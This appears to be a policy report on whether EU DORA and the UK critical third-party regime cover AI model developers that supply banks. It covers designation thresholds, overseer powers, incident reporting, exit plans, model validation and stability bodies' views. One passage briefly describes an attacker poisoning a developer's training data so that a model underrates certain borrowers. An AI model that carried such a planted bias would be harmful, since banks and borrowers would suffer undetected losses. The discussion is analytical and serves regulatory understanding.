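A regulator that supervises only banks can tell each bank to improve its arrangements, but it cannot inspect the supplier they share. DORA and the UK regime give regulators that power, while still leaving each bank responsible for its own suppliers.

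### How the EU designates a supplier

The European Banking Authority and its EU counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA) decide together which suppliers are critical. DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for digital services, and the authorities first collect these registers to find out which firms rely on which suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.

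Article 31(2) of DORA sets four criteria:

- the effect on financial services if the supplier had a large-scale operational failure;
- the importance of the firms that rely on it;
- whether they rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* turns these criteria into a two-step test. The first step is numerical, and a supplier must pass every part of it to reach the second.

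| What the authorities measure | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|
| Share of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, that use the supplier | 10% |
| Share of that category's total assets that those firms hold | 10% |
| Systemically important banks that use it | One global bank, three others, or one other with an importance score above 3,000 |
| Other systemically important firms that use it | One exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
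| Share of firms in one category that have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to switch | 10% on either measure |

Only services that support a firm's critical or important functions count toward a model developer's total. A bank's use of a model to approve payments would probably count, but its use of the same model to draft emails would not.

In a category of 4,000 firms with €40 trillion in assets, a supplier would need at least 400 customers with combined assets of at least €4 trillion. A supplier to only the five largest firms might easily pass the asset test but have too few customers. One that serves 1,000 tiny firms might fail only the asset test.

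In the lending case, the supplier of the credit-scoring model used by 100 banks would probably fail this step. The EU has several thousand banks, so 100 of them fall well short of 10%, even if they make most of the loans to small companies in some countries. The supplier would also fail if it served only banks, because it needs at least one systemically important customer that is not a bank. But the authorities assess the whole supplier rather than a single model, so a developer could pass because of its other products.

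In the second step, the authorities judge how badly a stoppage would hurt the firms that use the supplier, how much those firms depend on one another, whether the service is critical to their activities, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors that support other important services.

The data used in an assessment may be somewhat old, because the authorities use the latest figures they have during the year of the assessment or, where applicable, those available by the end of the year before. If banks adopt a new model quickly, many could depend on it before it shows up in an assessment.

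The authorities must notify a supplier they consider critical, and the supplier can send them a reasoned statement before they make a final decision. It might argue, for instance, that banks could move to a competitor within weeks. If the authorities still designate the supplier as critical, it must tell its financial customers about the designation, and oversight begins no later than a month after the authorities notify it of the decision, according to the text of the law in Advisera's *Article 31*.

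Under DORA, the authorities cannot designate a financial firm as a critical third party for supplying technology to other financial firms. A large bank that built a credit-scoring model and sold it to 500 competitors would be exempt from designation, although it would still have its own banking supervisor.

A supplier can also ask to be designated as critical. It must then provide evidence that it meets the usual principles and criteria, according to a 2025 regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025), a website that publishes EU law.

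### The first list and the AI developers

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. The 19 suppliers on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The authorities do not appear to have added any since.

The criteria may explain why the list has no dedicated model developer. Business Quarter reports that financial firms are introducing AI in research, software development and customer operations, and much of that work may not count as a critical or important function. Many firms also get their models through another company, which makes the developer harder to identify in the registers.

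A model can come under DORA's oversight through a company already on its list of critical providers. Google sells its own Gemini models through Google Cloud, while Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models through their clouds. The overseer of one of these companies can examine the AI services it provides to banks, but has no direct power over a separate company that developed the model.

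At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials gave no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) describes the regulators' message as a signal that DORA could eventually reach these companies.

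One likely reason for a company to volunteer for supervision is that a bank's risk department would find it easier to approve a supplier that EU authorities already examine. However, a developer that serves 6% of banks and 8% of every other category would fail the numerical test even if it wanted to join.

### What the overseer can demand

Each designated supplier has one of the three EU authorities as its lead overseer. *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (Springlex, 2022) gives the role to the authority responsible for the firms with the largest share of assets. If banks hold most of the assets, for example, the European Banking Authority takes the role. A joint team of EU and national officials helps with examinations. DORA, the EU law, requires the team's members to have expertise in information technology and operational risk, but does not require any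 of them to know how to test a credit model.

The lead overseer can request contracts, audit reports, incident reports and other documents. A supplier may decline a simple request but must comply with a formal decision. The overseer can also summon the supplier's representatives to give explanations, examine its records and data, and enter and seal its premises.

These powers are weaker outside the EU, which matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because both are American. The overseer must first try to meet its goals through the supplier's EU subsidiary or premises. It can inspect a site abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority, once notified, does not object. If it cannot inspect, it relies on the facts it has and can take the missing inspection into account in its recommendations.

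A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The overseer must give it at least 30 days to comply first. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the daily maximum is about €274,000:

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ €274,000

Over six months this comes to about €50 million, or 0.5% of annual turnover. The same company could be fined up to €300 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

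### How far recommendations bind

The lead overseer sends recommendations to the supplier within three months of an investigation or inspection. For example, it might ask a cloud company to separate two data centres so that one fault cannot stop both. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it will not.

DORA does not compel suppliers to follow the overseer's recommendations. The daily penalties enforce only the overseer's right to information, to inspections and to reports on what the supplier has done. If a supplier fails to reply or gives a poor explanation for refusing, the overseer can publish its name and the nature of the problem. That could alarm customers, so large suppliers will probably follow most recommendations.

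National regulators can put pressure on a supplier through the banks that use it. They tell these banks about the risks the overseer has found, and each bank must take those risks into account. If a regulator thinks a bank has not dealt with them properly, it can warn the bank that it may issue an order within 60 days unless suitable contract terms address the risks. As a last resort, it can order the bank to stop using all or part of the service until the supplier has fixed the problem or, where necessary, to end the contract.

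The threat to make banks stop using a supplier is least credible against the suppliers that matter most. To be designated, a supplier has to be hard to replace for a substantial share of its market. If regulators told every bank to stop using such a supplier at once, they could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. A narrower order is more realistic, such as barring banks from moving more payment systems to the supplier, or suspending one feature the banks can do without.

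Regulators in different countries may also disagree. One might order its banks to suspend a service while another accepts the supplier's explanation. The lead overseer can then send them an opinion to encourage a common approach, but the opinion is neither binding nor public.

### Four cloud companies in the UK

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties. It usually acts on the recommendation of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but it can act without a recommendation. It can designate a supplier if disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. This test has no numerical threshold like DORA's 10%, so the Treasury could designate the supplier in the lending case if it thought disruption at 100 banks could pose such a threat.

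The regime took effect on 1 January 2025, but it covered no supplier until the first designations came into force on 13 July 2026. They apply to the regional companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle that the FCA lists. More may follow, since the law sets no limit on the number, according to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

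Earlier in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the first round of designations include AI as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). All four companies in that round were designated as cloud and technology suppliers, though at least three also sell access to AI models.

Like EU authorities, UK regulators can collect information from these companies and assess their resilience. They can also make and enforce rules for critical third parties, which gives them a firmer basis for changing a supplier's conduct than recommendations under DORA give EU authorities. All four companies must already follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for financial firms, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties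 regime to life’*. They must also keep in touch with regulators and customers during major incidents.

Oversight covers only the systemic services that a company provides to UK finance, so it excludes Amazon's retail business, for example. The computers that run a bank's payments are an obvious candidate. Whether a cloud company's AI service is systemic depends on how banks use it. Regulators have little reason to treat it as systemic if banks use it only to summarise meetings, but they could have more reason if banks use it to approve payments or loans. The public list names companies but not their systemic services, so an outsider cannot tell whether any AI service is included.

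The two regimes overlap, since Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are critical suppliers in both. In January 2026, the EU and UK authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing such companies. It could spare suppliers from answering the same questions twice and help each side learn of weaknesses the other has found.

### How much UK firms depend on outside AI

The best recent evidence comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey covered 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, of which 105 answered the full set of questions. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in the 2024 survey.

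Only about 7% of reported systems were highly material, compared with 16% in 2024. The share of all systems that were both highly material and externally supplied therefore fell:

2024: 0.16 × 0.35 ≈ 5.6%

2026: 0.07 × 0.53 ≈ 3.7%

Wraight notes that the number of highly material systems rose between the surveys, and that their share fell because the total grew faster. The lower share therefore does not mean that dependence has declined. A higher share of these systems also came from outside, so the number supplied externally must have risen by roughly half or more.

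The comparison over time is less certain than the 2026 figures because the regulators surveyed a different group of firms and changed the scope of the questions. They present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part. A few heavy users also have a large influence on the results. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems.

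The survey also suggests that firms would struggle to find a fault in a supplier's model. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the systems they bought. Even honest assurances could miss a fault that the supplier had not noticed.

About 40% of firms rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such suppliers.

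### Models behind clouds and software vendors

A developer can supply a model to much of the financial sector even if few banks or insurers buy it directly. Suppose 1,000 insurers operate in the EU. A developer sells its model directly to 40 of them, which use it to assess claims. Eight software vendors build claims products on the same model, and each vendor serves another 30 insurers. Then 40 + (8 × 30) = 280 insurers, or 28%, use the model.

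If the authorities count only direct contracts, the developer has 4% of the market and each vendor has 3%. None reaches the 10% threshold, so this business alone cannot make any of them a critical third party. If the authorities trace the model through the vendors, the developer is well over the threshold for the number of firms, though it must still pass the other tests.

DORA's designation rules give the authorities good grounds for tracing concentration risk to subcontractors. A recital to the European Commission's regulation states that the authorities should also assess subcontractors and designate them where applicable. One of the criteria in the second step covers services that a supplier "ultimately" provides. The numerical tests do not require a direct contract, although they do not mention subcontractors.

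Getting the data is harder. An insurer may know that its claims software uses AI but not whose model it uses, and the vendor can switch models between annual registers. Updates add to the uncertainty. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for October 2025 report that a workshop of the consortium, a group of public and private experts, listed disruption from model updates among the main risks of relying on outside AI.

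The authorities can learn more when a model comes through a designated cloud company. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) requires such a company to give its overseer information on its subcontracting. The overseer can also ask about any business to which the company has outsourced work. But if the cloud company runs a licensed copy of the model on its own machines, it could argue that the developer has supplied a product and is not a subcontractor. The eight small vendors in the example have no duty to report to a lead overseer, because they are not critical suppliers.

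Open-weight models are the hardest to trace. If 200 banks download the same model and run it themselves, they may have no contract with the developer to enter in a register. A bank that rents servers for the model will list the server company. The authorities could then see 200 banks spread across a dozen server companies and conclude that the market is healthy, even though every bank uses the same model.

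## Whether a wrong answer counts as an operational failure

Even if the authorities found out that 200 banks run the same open-weight model, and that it gives wrong answers about the same borrowers at all of them, DORA and the UK regime would help only if they cover wrong answers as a kind of failure. Neither law mentions a model's wrong answers, so whether they are covered depends on how lawyers read general terms such as "incident", "disruption" and "quality".

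### Four legal tests

Article 3(8) of DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), defines an "ICT-related incident" (ICT is information and communication technology). An incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that a financial firm did not plan, that "compromises the security of the network and information systems", and that harms either the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data" or the firm's services. Firms must record every incident and report the major ones to their supervisor.

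Article 3(29) defines ICT concentration risk as dependence on critical suppliers whose "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" could endanger a firm's important functions, cause it large losses or threaten the EU's financial stability. Read literally, the definition includes only suppliers that the authorities have designated as critical, so it does not currently cover a bank's dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic.

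The first criterion for designating a supplier, in Article 31(2)(a), is how a "large scale operational failure to provide its services" would affect the "stability, continuity or quality" of financial services.

The UK test, in section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, concerns the harm that "a failure in, or disruption to, the provision of" a supplier's services could do to the financial system. Section 312L does not define disruption, but the Prudential Regulation Authority does in its *Critical Third Parties* rules, which apply to suppliers that the Treasury has already designated. Its definition includes partial "degradation to the quality" of a service and a service "not performing as intended". Under these rules, a supplier must report an event that seriously disrupts the delivery of a systemic service or seriously harms its financial customers' data or other assets.

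### The case for outages and breaches only

A lawyer for a model developer could argue:

1. The authorities designate a supplier because of the harm that would follow if its service failed or suffered disruption.
2. An incident has to harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.
3. The remedies keep a service running, restore it or move it to another supplier.
4. A model that gives wrong answers is still available, and no one has stolen or tampered with any data.
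5. Wrong answers are therefore outside both laws.

Designation depends on failure or disruption. DORA's phrase "failure to provide" most naturally describes a supplier that stops delivering its service. The word "quality" in the same criterion describes financial services after the supplier has failed, so it gives little support to a wider reading that includes wrong answers. For instance, a bank that loses its fraud-checking model may go on accepting payments but check them less well. The UK wording is a little looser, since a service can suffer disruption without stopping. The Bank of England's *FMI critical third party service providers* justifies the UK regime by the danger that one supplier becomes a single point of failure for many firms. A shared error, like an outage, could fit that description.

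Designation determines which suppliers the authorities oversee, but not everything they may examine afterwards. The more serious problem with a test based on stoppages is that it can miss suppliers whose errors do more harm than their outages. If a credit-scoring model used by 100 banks is down for two days, the banks postpone some loan decisions and little harm follows. An authority that considers only stoppages would therefore conclude that the supplier is unimportant, even though all 100 banks would accumulate bad loans if the model were wrong for a year.

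The premise about data omits part of DORA's definition, under which harm to a firm's services is enough even if its data are intact. A bank that misjudges its borrowers is arguably providing a worse lending service, but it is harder to show that the error has compromised the security of a system. DORA uses the definition of security in the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which covers more than protection from attackers. In February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped T2, the eurozone's main system for large payments, for about ten hours. Firms reported this as a major incident although no one had attacked T2, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee critical suppliers under DORA.

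The storage fault, however, stopped a system from doing what its engineers had built it to do. A model that runs as built but makes poor judgements is hard to describe as insecure. This is the best argument for the narrow reading, and it is probably right about honest errors in lending.

Payments are an exception, and the clearest case in which DORA covers a correlated error. Under Article 3(9), an event at a bank or payment firm can be a payment-related incident without compromising security, as long as it harms payment services or payment data. Suppose 100 banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud, and an update makes it block thousands of legitimate payments. Each bank would have to report the event if the harm to its payment services was great enough, even though the model is running and no one has attacked it.

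### The case for including poor quality

Several other provisions describe a service that is bad rather than missing.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| "quality" of the supplier's services | DORA, Article 33(3)(a) | What the overseer must assess at a critical supplier |
| "deterioration of the quality" of ICT services | DORA, Article 28(8) | What firms' exit plans must take into account |
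| "other type of shortfall" | DORA, Article 3(29) | What counts as concentration risk |
| "defective" performance | DORA, Article 3(22) | Which of a firm's functions are critical or important |
| "not performing as intended" | PRA rules | What counts as disruption at a UK critical third party |

A developer could reply that quality in a technology contract usually means speed and reliability. That is reasonable for rented servers but less convincing for a model, because its answers are the whole product. The overseer of a designated cloud company could therefore ask how the company checks the accuracy of the AI services it sells to banks. The overseer would have to connect the question to ICT risk, the subject of the assessment.

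The phrase "other type of shortfall" also supports the wider reading. It would add little if it covered only other ways of not delivering a service, because "unavailability" and "failure" already cover most of those. This is a reason not to apply lawyers' common assumption that general words at the end of a list mean more of the same kind. The definition also mentions large losses, which are the main harm in the lending case. A shared error at a designated supplier can therefore probably count as concentration risk.

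The argument from data integrity is weaker. A wrong credit score is inaccurate data, so the model could be said to have damaged the integrity of the bank's data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out how firms classify incidents, describes a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification of data" that makes it inaccurate or incomplete. A model that produces a wrong score creates new data rather than modifying existing data, and the bank authorised it to do so. The Commission wrote this description for measuring data losses, not for interpreting all of DORA, but a supervisor would probably follow it.

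The PRA's wording covers errors most easily. Although a developer intends to release a new version of its model, it does not intend the model to underprice loans, so a model that does this is not performing as intended. The disruption must still be serious and affect a systemic service, and the PRA's definition cannot widen the section 312L test that the Treasury applies when designating a supplier.

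On the most plausible reading of DORA, poor answers can count as a risk that firms and overseers must manage in advance. In areas other than payments, though, firms probably do not have to report them as incidents afterwards. The UK rules can cover poor answers at both stages, but only at the four cloud companies the Treasury has designated.

### Five failures compared

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and, in most cases, crosses at least two further thresholds. The European Commission's thresholds include affecting more than 100,000 clients or 10% of those who use the service, lasting more than 24 hours, and costing more than €100,000. A firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

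When a widely used model is down for two days, staff notice within minutes. A bank that loses its fraud checks would pass the reporting threshold for downtime after two hours, and probably the one for clients soon afterwards, so its supervisor would hear within a day. In the UK, a designated supplier has to report as soon as practicable. Banks there will have detailed reporting rules from 18 March 2027, under the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) and the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026). Until then, they report incidents under a general duty to be open with regulators, as the law firm HFW's *UK* briefing explains.

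In the lending error, a faulty update makes 100 banks underprice certain loans, and the losses arrive a year or two later. A bank would probably not have to report the error, because the security of its systems is intact, even though the error would probably meet the thresholds. It lasts far longer than 24 hours. Borrowers with underpriced loans are not worse off, and the Commission's list of costs does not mention loan defaults, but it does include forgone revenue. A bank that charged half a percentage point too little on €50 million of loans would forgo €250,000 a year, well above the €100,000 threshold.

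A UK bank would arguably have to tell its regulators about serious losses of this kind under the general duty to be open. If its supplier were a critical third party and the scoring service were systemic, the supplier would probably have to report a serious disruption too, though either company could report the fault only after noticing it.

The law's requirements are less clear when a new version of a model gives different answers that are not obviously worse. Suppose an insurer's model normally sends 8% of 1,000 daily claims to a human checker, and after an unannounced update it sends 12%. The daily count rises from about 80 to 120, and chance rarely moves it by more than 17, so the insurer could notice the change on the first day. If the new version instead sends a different 8% of claims, the count would not show the change.

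The insurer did not plan the update, which meets one part of DORA's definition of an incident, but a change in answers does not by itself compromise security. The insurer's contract with the supplier may be more useful, because DORA requires contracts for services that support critical or important functions to include "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". The supplier must also give notice of developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If the targets cover only response times and hours of availability, the supplier can replace the model without giving notice. UK rules more directly require a designated supplier to assess the risks of any change to a systemic service, and to test and approve the change before introducing it. Even so, a supplier could test whether the new version runs reliably without testing whether it assesses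 claims well.

**The weakened service.** Suppose heavy demand leads a supplier to send some requests to a smaller, less accurate model for three days. If responses also become very slow, staff notice at once, and the event is a partial outage that DORA covers. If the speed stays the same, banks may never notice, although the supplier knows from the start. The PRA's definition clearly includes this as a partial loss of quality. DORA is less clear, but the banks would have a stronger argument for calling it an incident than in the lending case, because the supplier's system is no longer working normally. Whether they hear about it in time depends mainly on the supplier's contractual duty to notify them.

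The argument from data integrity is strongest when an attacker breaks into a developer's systems and alters the training data so that the model underrates certain borrowers. Someone has modified data without permission, and the credit scores are inaccurate as a result. A bank that discovered the attack would probably have to report it, because the damage to its data and the length of the incident would each cross a reporting threshold. This is less certain if the attacker only publishes false web pages that the developer later collects, because no one has modified data without permission. In either case, the bank might not find out for years.

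Poisoned data could lead to bad loans identical to those in the lending case. DORA would probably require a report about the loans caused by poisoned data but not about the others, even though the banks and their borrowers would suffer the same losses.

### Exit plans and backup suppliers

Before a bank signs a contract that supports a critical or important function, Article 29 of DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with "closely connected" ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

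These checks concern the bank's own contracts. Article 29 does not require the bank to find out whether its competitors use the same supplier, so 100 banks could each complete the assessment correctly and still all choose the same model. It also does not expressly require a bank to check whether two of its suppliers run the same model. Two vendors that build on one developer's model could count as "closely connected", but the phrase fits companies with a common owner at least as well. The bank must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor, which gives it a reason to ask vendors whose model they use.

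Article 28 also requires the bank to have an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The bank must test the plan and review it periodically. The plan must allow for deteriorating quality, so preparing only for the supplier's bankruptcy is not enough.

A backup works well when the fault is confined to the system it replaces. The operators of T2 restored it in February 2025 by switching to a second site, whose storage did not have the fault. If the fault had been in software that both sites ran, the second site could have failed in the same way. A backup AI supplier has the same weakness if it uses the same model as the first.

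| What goes wrong | Backup vendor uses the same developer's model | Backup vendor uses another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| The first vendor's servers stop | The backup works | The backup works |
| The developer's service stops | The backup stops too | The backup works |
| The model misjudges a type of loan | The backup repeats the error | The backup may repeat the error |

The table assumes that the vendors reach the model through the developer's own service. A backup running on a private copy would survive an outage of that service.

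Even a backup model from another developer is only a partial remedy. Hossain and colleagues' figures for three leading models imply that two models, each with an 8% error rate, would both be wrong on about one item in 20. If loan decisions followed the same pattern, the backup would repeat about 60% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

Timing is also a problem. The bank knows at once that it has to switch when there is an outage, but in the lending case nothing prompts it to switch until the losses appear. DORA calls for continuity tests in which the quality of an important function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", but a test that begins by announcing that the model is faulty leaves out the hardest step, which is discovering the fault.

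### The first year of incident reports

EU financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. Third parties, including technology suppliers, infrastructure providers and other financial firms, caused 29% of them, about 980. Each affected firm files its own report, so one supplier's failure can produce dozens of reports, and these counts do not show how many separate failures there were.

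System failures made up 51% of incidents and cybersecurity incidents 10%, though firms could choose more than one type. Most incidents counted as major because of how long they lasted or how many clients and transactions they affected. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and about half reportedly cost less than €1,000. The authorities suggest that quick detection and repair may have limited the damage. That is plausible for outages, but it doesn't apply to errors that take a year to detect.

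The European Union's official report form has no category for a wrong answer by a model. A bank that wanted to report the lending error could still describe it fairly well. It could choose "system failure" or "other" as the type, "third-party failures" as a root cause, and "lending management" as the affected process, and it could name the supplier and software version. Among the detailed root causes, poor change management and insufficient software testing are closer to the error than "software performance", for which the form's examples are slow responses and wasteful use of computing power.

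An official who read that report would understand what had happened, but to one who only counted categories, the error would look like a server crash. The authorities' published totals therefore can't show whether any of the 3,383 incidents involved wrong answers, and their only reference to AI is a warning about the potential use of highly capable AI tools.

The deadlines also suit outages better than wrong answers. A firm must normally send its final report, with actual figures for the damage, within a month of the intermediate one. A bank that did report a lending error promptly would have little idea of its eventual losses by that deadline. The authorities left out about 15% of the major incidents from 2025 because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026.

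Under certain conditions, a supplier can file a single report on behalf of all the firms an incident has affected, which would suit correlated errors well. A developer that discovered a fault in its credit model could in principle list all 100 banks at once, and supervisors would see the common cause immediately. The authorities also plan to analyse incident reports together with firms' registers of contracts, which should help them trace failures to particular critical suppliers. Neither arrangement would help supervisors find a lending error that no one had classified as an incident.

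## Model-risk rules and financial stability policy

Model risk management rules and financial stability policy both deal with wrong answers more directly than incident reporting does. Under the model risk rules, a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on, whether or not anything has broken. Financial stability policy considers all the banks together, so it could in principle deal with 100 of them making the same mistake.

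### How a bank checks a model

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published principles on model risk management in 2023. In the US, three bank regulators replaced their guidance from 2011 in April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. A bank that follows these documents goes through roughly five steps:

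1. It lists the model in an inventory and ranks it by how much harm a mistake could do.
2. The team that builds or buys the model tests it on data similar to the bank's own.
3. Other staff, who had no part in building or choosing the model, validate it. They judge whether its design makes sense ("conceptual soundness") and compare its predictions with what happened ("outcomes analysis").
4. Managers approve the model for particular purposes, often with limits, such as a maximum loan size.
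5. The bank monitors the results and validates the model again after a major change.

Outcomes analysis is the step most likely to reveal a lending error. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 5,000 loans will default. The validators expect about 100 defaults, and if the loans are independent, the number will rarely exceed 120 by chance. If 160 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or the economy has worsened in a way the model didn't account for.

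Neither document is strictly a binding rule. The UK principles are expectations that supervisors raise with banks. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so they don't cover many smaller lenders that might buy a scoring tool.

The US guidance is weaker still. It has no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that supervisors can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

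The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a vendor's statistical model that estimates default risk from a company's accounts, but not a large language model that a bank asks to read the same accounts and return a score. If the language model only converts the accounts into inputs for the statistical model, the guidance presumably covers the statistical model but not the conversion, although a mistake in either could lead to the same bad loan.

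Banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the general expectations for all their activities, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. But those expectations include much less detail on how to test a model. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, which could lead to further guidance.

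The UK principles apply to any technology, and the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to MPs from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. The PRA discussed how to apply them to AI with the chief risk officers of large firms in October 2025 and planned to build on them in 2026.

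### Validating a model from outside

A general-purpose model's developer usually discloses little about the training data, so the bank's validators can't check whether some kinds of borrower are missing from it. They also can't trace how the model arrived at a particular score. As a result, they can do little to test the model's conceptual soundness. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that only 34% of management felt they fully grasped the complexities of the models they were using.

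The validators can still compare predictions with outcomes, but a language model makes this harder too. Suppose a bank tests the model on loans from 2021 because it already knows which ones defaulted. The model's training data may include news reports from 2023 about the same companies going bankrupt, in which case the model will seem better at predicting defaults than it is. Removing the companies' names helps, but a model may still identify a business from its town, industry and size.

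The cleanest test uses only loans made after the model's training data end. If the data end in January 2026 and bad loans typically take 18 months to default, the bank must wait until at least mid-2027 for its first useful results. The developer may well have replaced the model by then.

A score also depends on the instructions the bank gives the model and the documents it attaches, so the validators have to test the model, instructions and documents together. Adding a sentence to the instructions can change the scores as much as switching to a new version of the model.

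The limits in step 4 are therefore probably the most useful part of the process for a bought model. A bank might use the model only for loans below €50,000, or run it beside the old scorecard for a year and investigate large disagreements. Such limits reduce the bank's losses from an undetected fault, and if all 100 banks adopt them, they also reduce losses across the system.

### How 100 banks can approve the same fault

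In the lending case, a widely used model underestimates the risk of lending to small companies that depend on a single large customer. Suppose each of the 100 banks has 40 past loans to such companies. The model predicts a 2% default rate, but the true rate is 4%. A bank therefore expects 0.8 defaults and sees 1.6 on average, a difference of less than one loan.

Suppose the validators raise an alarm if there are three or more defaults, which would happen about 5% of the time if the model were right. With the fault, it happens about 21% of the time, so on average 79 banks raise no alarm. The other 21 have only weak evidence of a fault. A validator who checks 50 groups of borrowers this way expects about two false alarms even from a sound model, and may reasonably mistake a real alarm for one of them.

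Pooling the banks' loan data would make the fault obvious, but each bank has access to only its own 1%. Across all 4,000 loans, the model predicts 80 defaults, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 98. The actual number would be about 160.

Even the combined data can fail to reveal the model's error if they come only from years of economic growth. Companies with a single large customer may default no more often than others in those years, but much more often in a recession, when large customers cut their orders. If all 100 banks test the model on loans from growth years, its prediction of 2% will be correct in every test. This is a common-cause failure in the validations themselves, because they all lack data from a recession.

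Model risk management also has a different goal from financial stability policy. A validator decides whether a model is good enough for one bank, and should approve a shared model if it is the best available. The model's scores are no less accurate for that bank when many competitors use it too, so widespread use isn't a reason to reject it, though it may be the most important fact for the stability of the financial system.

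### What the stability bodies have said

Central banks and stability bodies have published a lot about AI since 2024, but much of it concerns dangers other than shared model errors. The foreword to the European Central Bank's November 2026 review, for example, warns of cyber threats, heavy reliance on a few suppliers and AI companies' valuations, which depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. A fall in those valuations could hurt even a bank that uses no AI, so it is a separate risk from a lending error shared by 100 banks, which could do harm even while AI shares are rising.

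Correlated decisions can also be harmful without being errors. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an AI agent that manages their cash, and all the agents withdraw deposits from a shaky bank within the same hour. Each agent has protected its own company, but together they may have caused the bank to fail. In the lending case, by contrast, each bank would regret its decision even if no other bank had made the same one. Most official concern about AI and herding is about situations closer to the deposit example.

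The ECB has mentioned the problem since at least 2024, when *The rise of artificial intelligence*, by Leitner, Singh and colleagues, warned that wide adoption of AI could increase herding and market correlation. The bank's latest research on the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), recommends better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities, according to EconoTimes. It also cautions that surveys of AI use are hard to compare because their definitions of AI and their respondents differ.

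The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system as a whole and can issue warnings and recommendations, but not rules. A December 2025 report from its scientific advisers, ESRB (2025), examines how features of AI could create systemic risk and what regulators and supervisors could do about it. One of these features is model uniformity, where many firms use the same or very similar models. The report also discusses externalities, the costs that one firm's choices impose on others. In a SUERF policy note based on the report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the advisers acknowledge how uncertain AI's longer-term economic effects remain.

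The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about externalities, warning that firms may have private reasons to use AI agents in ways that make markets more prone to sharp movements. The Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the UK financial system, divides AI risks into four groups: decisions by banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, failures of AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The lending case belongs in the first group, but the further work the Committee requested in March focuses on agents in payments and markets.

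Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Committee was considering what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. The Committee recognised that deposits and investments could move dangerously fast even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups.

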